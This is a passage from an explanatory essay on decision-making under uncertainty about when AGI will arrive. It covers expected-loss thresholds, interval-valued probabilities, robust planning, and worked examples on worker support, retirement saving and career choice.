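The rule stops being useful if *L* is unlimited. Some people count extinction as an almost infinite loss because it would prevent every future life. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. With a loss that large, the threshold falls to practically zero, and the rule would justify every precaution that has any chance of helping, including ones that contradict each other.

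What the forecast assumes people will do also matters. Another reader of their essay gave the example of asteroids. If people would certainly deflect any large asteroid, the chance of an impact is close to zero, but canceling the deflection program for that reason would be a mistake. Deciding whether a precaution is worthwhile requires a forecast of what would happen without it. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend asking forecasters conditional questions, such as how their dates would change with different levels of investment.

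### When nobody trusts the probability

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests using a range that shows how much is unknown. For example, a six-sided die might have three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so the strength of the evidence for rolling a star, which Lohn calls belief, is 1/6. As many as four sides could have one, so the plausibility is 4/6. An estimate of 1/3, based only on the visible sides, would hide that half the die is unknown. Lohn wants policymakers who ask for a probability to also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

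Lohn writes about catastrophes, but the method also works for dates. Suppose someone gives a weight of 20% to the evidence for AGI by 2050 and 30% to the evidence against it, and treats the other 50% as unknown. The probability of AGI by 2050 then lies between 20% and 70%. The cheap precaution is worth taking anywhere in this range, because its threshold is 5%. The expensive one is worth taking only if the probability is above 40%, so the evidence doesn't settle whether to take it.

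The weights are still guesses, and Lohn acknowledges that different ways of combining experts can give very different results. If two experts are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe and treat the remaining 85% and 80% as unknown, their combined belief in a catastrophe is 32%. If they treat the remainder as evidence against a catastrophe, their combined belief is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule.

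Another approach is to look for a plan that does tolerably well in many possible futures. Lempert, Popper and colleagues recommend this in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (2013) for cases of deep uncertainty, when people don't know or can't agree how likely events are or what their actions will lead to. Analysts start with a plan and test it against hundreds of possible futures to find out where it fails.

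Analysts tested a Californian water agency's long-range plan against 200 combinations of climate and other conditions. The plan cost far too much in about 120 of them, mostly when less rain fell, less of it soaked into the ground, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected, all at the same time. When the analysts kept the plan's first steps but added a check every five years, with corrections if a shortage was developing, that number fell to about 30.

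The analysts chose the cases to cover a range of conditions rather than to match their probabilities, so the 60% figure is not the original plan's chance of failing. This method still requires some forecasting, because someone has to decide which futures are plausible enough to test. For example, a planner who leaves out AGI by 2030 is treating its probability as zero.

In a 2019 handbook, Marchau and colleagues call the general approach "monitor and adapt". They think it is most likely to be worth the effort when uncertainty is deep, there are many options, and the problem is too complex for expert intuition.

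### What to watch for

Planners who intend to adapt need to know what would change their minds. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people should reconsider long timelines if AI completes several-week software projects by itself or automates more than half of AI research. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends committing to responses in advance, because institutions may otherwise freeze or improvise in a crisis.

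Sarma and colleagues warn against automatic "trip wires". AI has passed professional exams and beaten tests that were expected to challenge it for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They would use signs to prompt a fresh assessment. Reassessing is more flexible but easier to put off, so committing in advance seems better for responses that people will be tempted to delay.

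A sign is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours in November 2026, it will reach two 40-hour working weeks around May 2027. If human-level AI followed two years later, a program started in May 2027 that took three years to set up would be too late.

Sarma and colleagues consider specific forecast dates weak evidence, but put more trust in the growth of computing power and investment and in the general shift toward earlier forecasts. They advise governments to prepare for AGI as military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. Some preparations, such as hiring people who can evaluate AI systems, are useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. For preparations that depend on timing, planners should state which dates they are assuming.

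Sarma and colleagues want governments to assume the earlier plausible dates for dangerous capabilities, because being caught unprepared would be much worse than building test facilities too soon. They admit that this reasoning, taken far enough, can justify almost any spending. Premature regulation also has drawbacks that are easy to overlook, such as rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

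### A public choice: help for displaced workers

Governments may need to support workers whom machines replace. Sarma and colleagues suggest building the necessary systems in advance, because that takes years of legislation and administration, but timing the support itself by observed effects, such as job losses and falling wages. The table compares this plan with two others, using invented numbers for the total of government spending and harm to workers.

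| Plan | Mass automation by 2032 | Mass automation around 2050 | None this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then respond | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Start the full program now | 17 | 17 | 12 |
| Build the system now and expand it as jobs disappear | 20 | 15 | 2 |

Whichever future occurs, the staged plan of building first and expanding later is at most 3 worse than the best plan for that future. Waiting can be 13 worse, and starting the full program now can be 12 worse. A government could choose the staged plan for this reason without agreeing on how likely each future is.

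Lempert and colleagues would also ask what someone would have to believe to prefer a different plan. If the chance of no mass automation this century is 20%, the full program is better on average only if the chance of mass automation by 2032 is above 72%. A government that thinks the chance is lower than that can choose the staged plan without settling the exact date.

The answer depends on jobs disappearing gradually. If they vanished within months, the government might not expand the system in time, and retraining would be little use without comparable jobs to move to. Raising the 20 in the table to 30 would make the full program the safest choice by a small margin. Even Narayanan and Kapoor might accept some preparation, since they think preparing for economic disruption needs less justification than restricting AI.

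### Saving for retirement

Some people wonder whether to save at all if AI may kill everyone or make everyone rich. Take a 35-year-old deciding whether to put away $10,000 until age 65. At 4% a year above inflation, it would grow to about $32,400. Let *q* be the chance that AI makes the money useless by then. If a dollar at 65 is worth as much to this person as a dollar today, saving is better as long as

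(1 − *q*) × 3.24 > 1,

which is true for any *q* below 69%. If they already have a good pension and value an extra dollar at 65 only half as much, the limit is 38%.

The LEAP experts' dates imply slightly less than a 50% chance of AGI by 2056, when this person will be 65. If AGI would have a 50% chance of making savings useless, *q* is about 24%, and saving is worthwhile with or without a good pension. For someone certain that AGI will arrive by 2056, *q* is 50%, and saving is still worthwhile unless they already have a good pension. A large disagreement about dates therefore changes the decision only for people with a good pension.

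The calculation leaves out the possibility that the person loses their job to AI while food and rent still cost money. Savings would then be worth more than usual, and the person would need them sooner. This is a reason to save more and to keep some of the money accessible before retirement.

### Choosing a career

Marchau and colleagues count choosing a profession among the deeply uncertain decisions that individuals face. For example, a 20-year-old could start work now or spend ten years training as a surgeon. If the training costs $40,000 a year, including lost wages, and then raises income by $60,000 a year for 30 years, the total cost is $400,000 and the total gain is $1.8 million, ignoring interest. By the threshold rule, the training is worthwhile if the chance of a full career is above 22%. A shorter career could also be enough, since the training pays for itself after about seven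 years of work, around 2043.

The LEAP forecasts put the chance of AGI at about 27% by 2043 and 60% by 2065, so training as a surgeon looks like a good investment. Someone who sees a 90% chance that machines will replace surgeons by 2035 would consider it a bad one. Unlike the decision to save for retirement, this choice depends on whose forecast is right.

The student needs a forecast of when people will stop paying surgeons, which could be much later than AGI. LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, and patients may want a human surgeon long after a machine could do the operation. People could stop paying translators before AGI, because a machine can replace people in one job without matching them at everything.

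The student also doesn't have to decide everything at 20. They could choose a course that leads to a widely useful degree after three years, and reconsider if hospitals cut training posts two years in a row. As with the water plan, the first steps stay the same and the later ones depend on what happens.

Others hope to work on AI safety later. Yudkowsky advises them to spend a couple of hours every six months on their best plan for making AGI safe, do some work on it, and publish it even if it isn't good enough. This takes so little time that it is worth doing under almost any forecast, and they may also find out whether they are good at the work.
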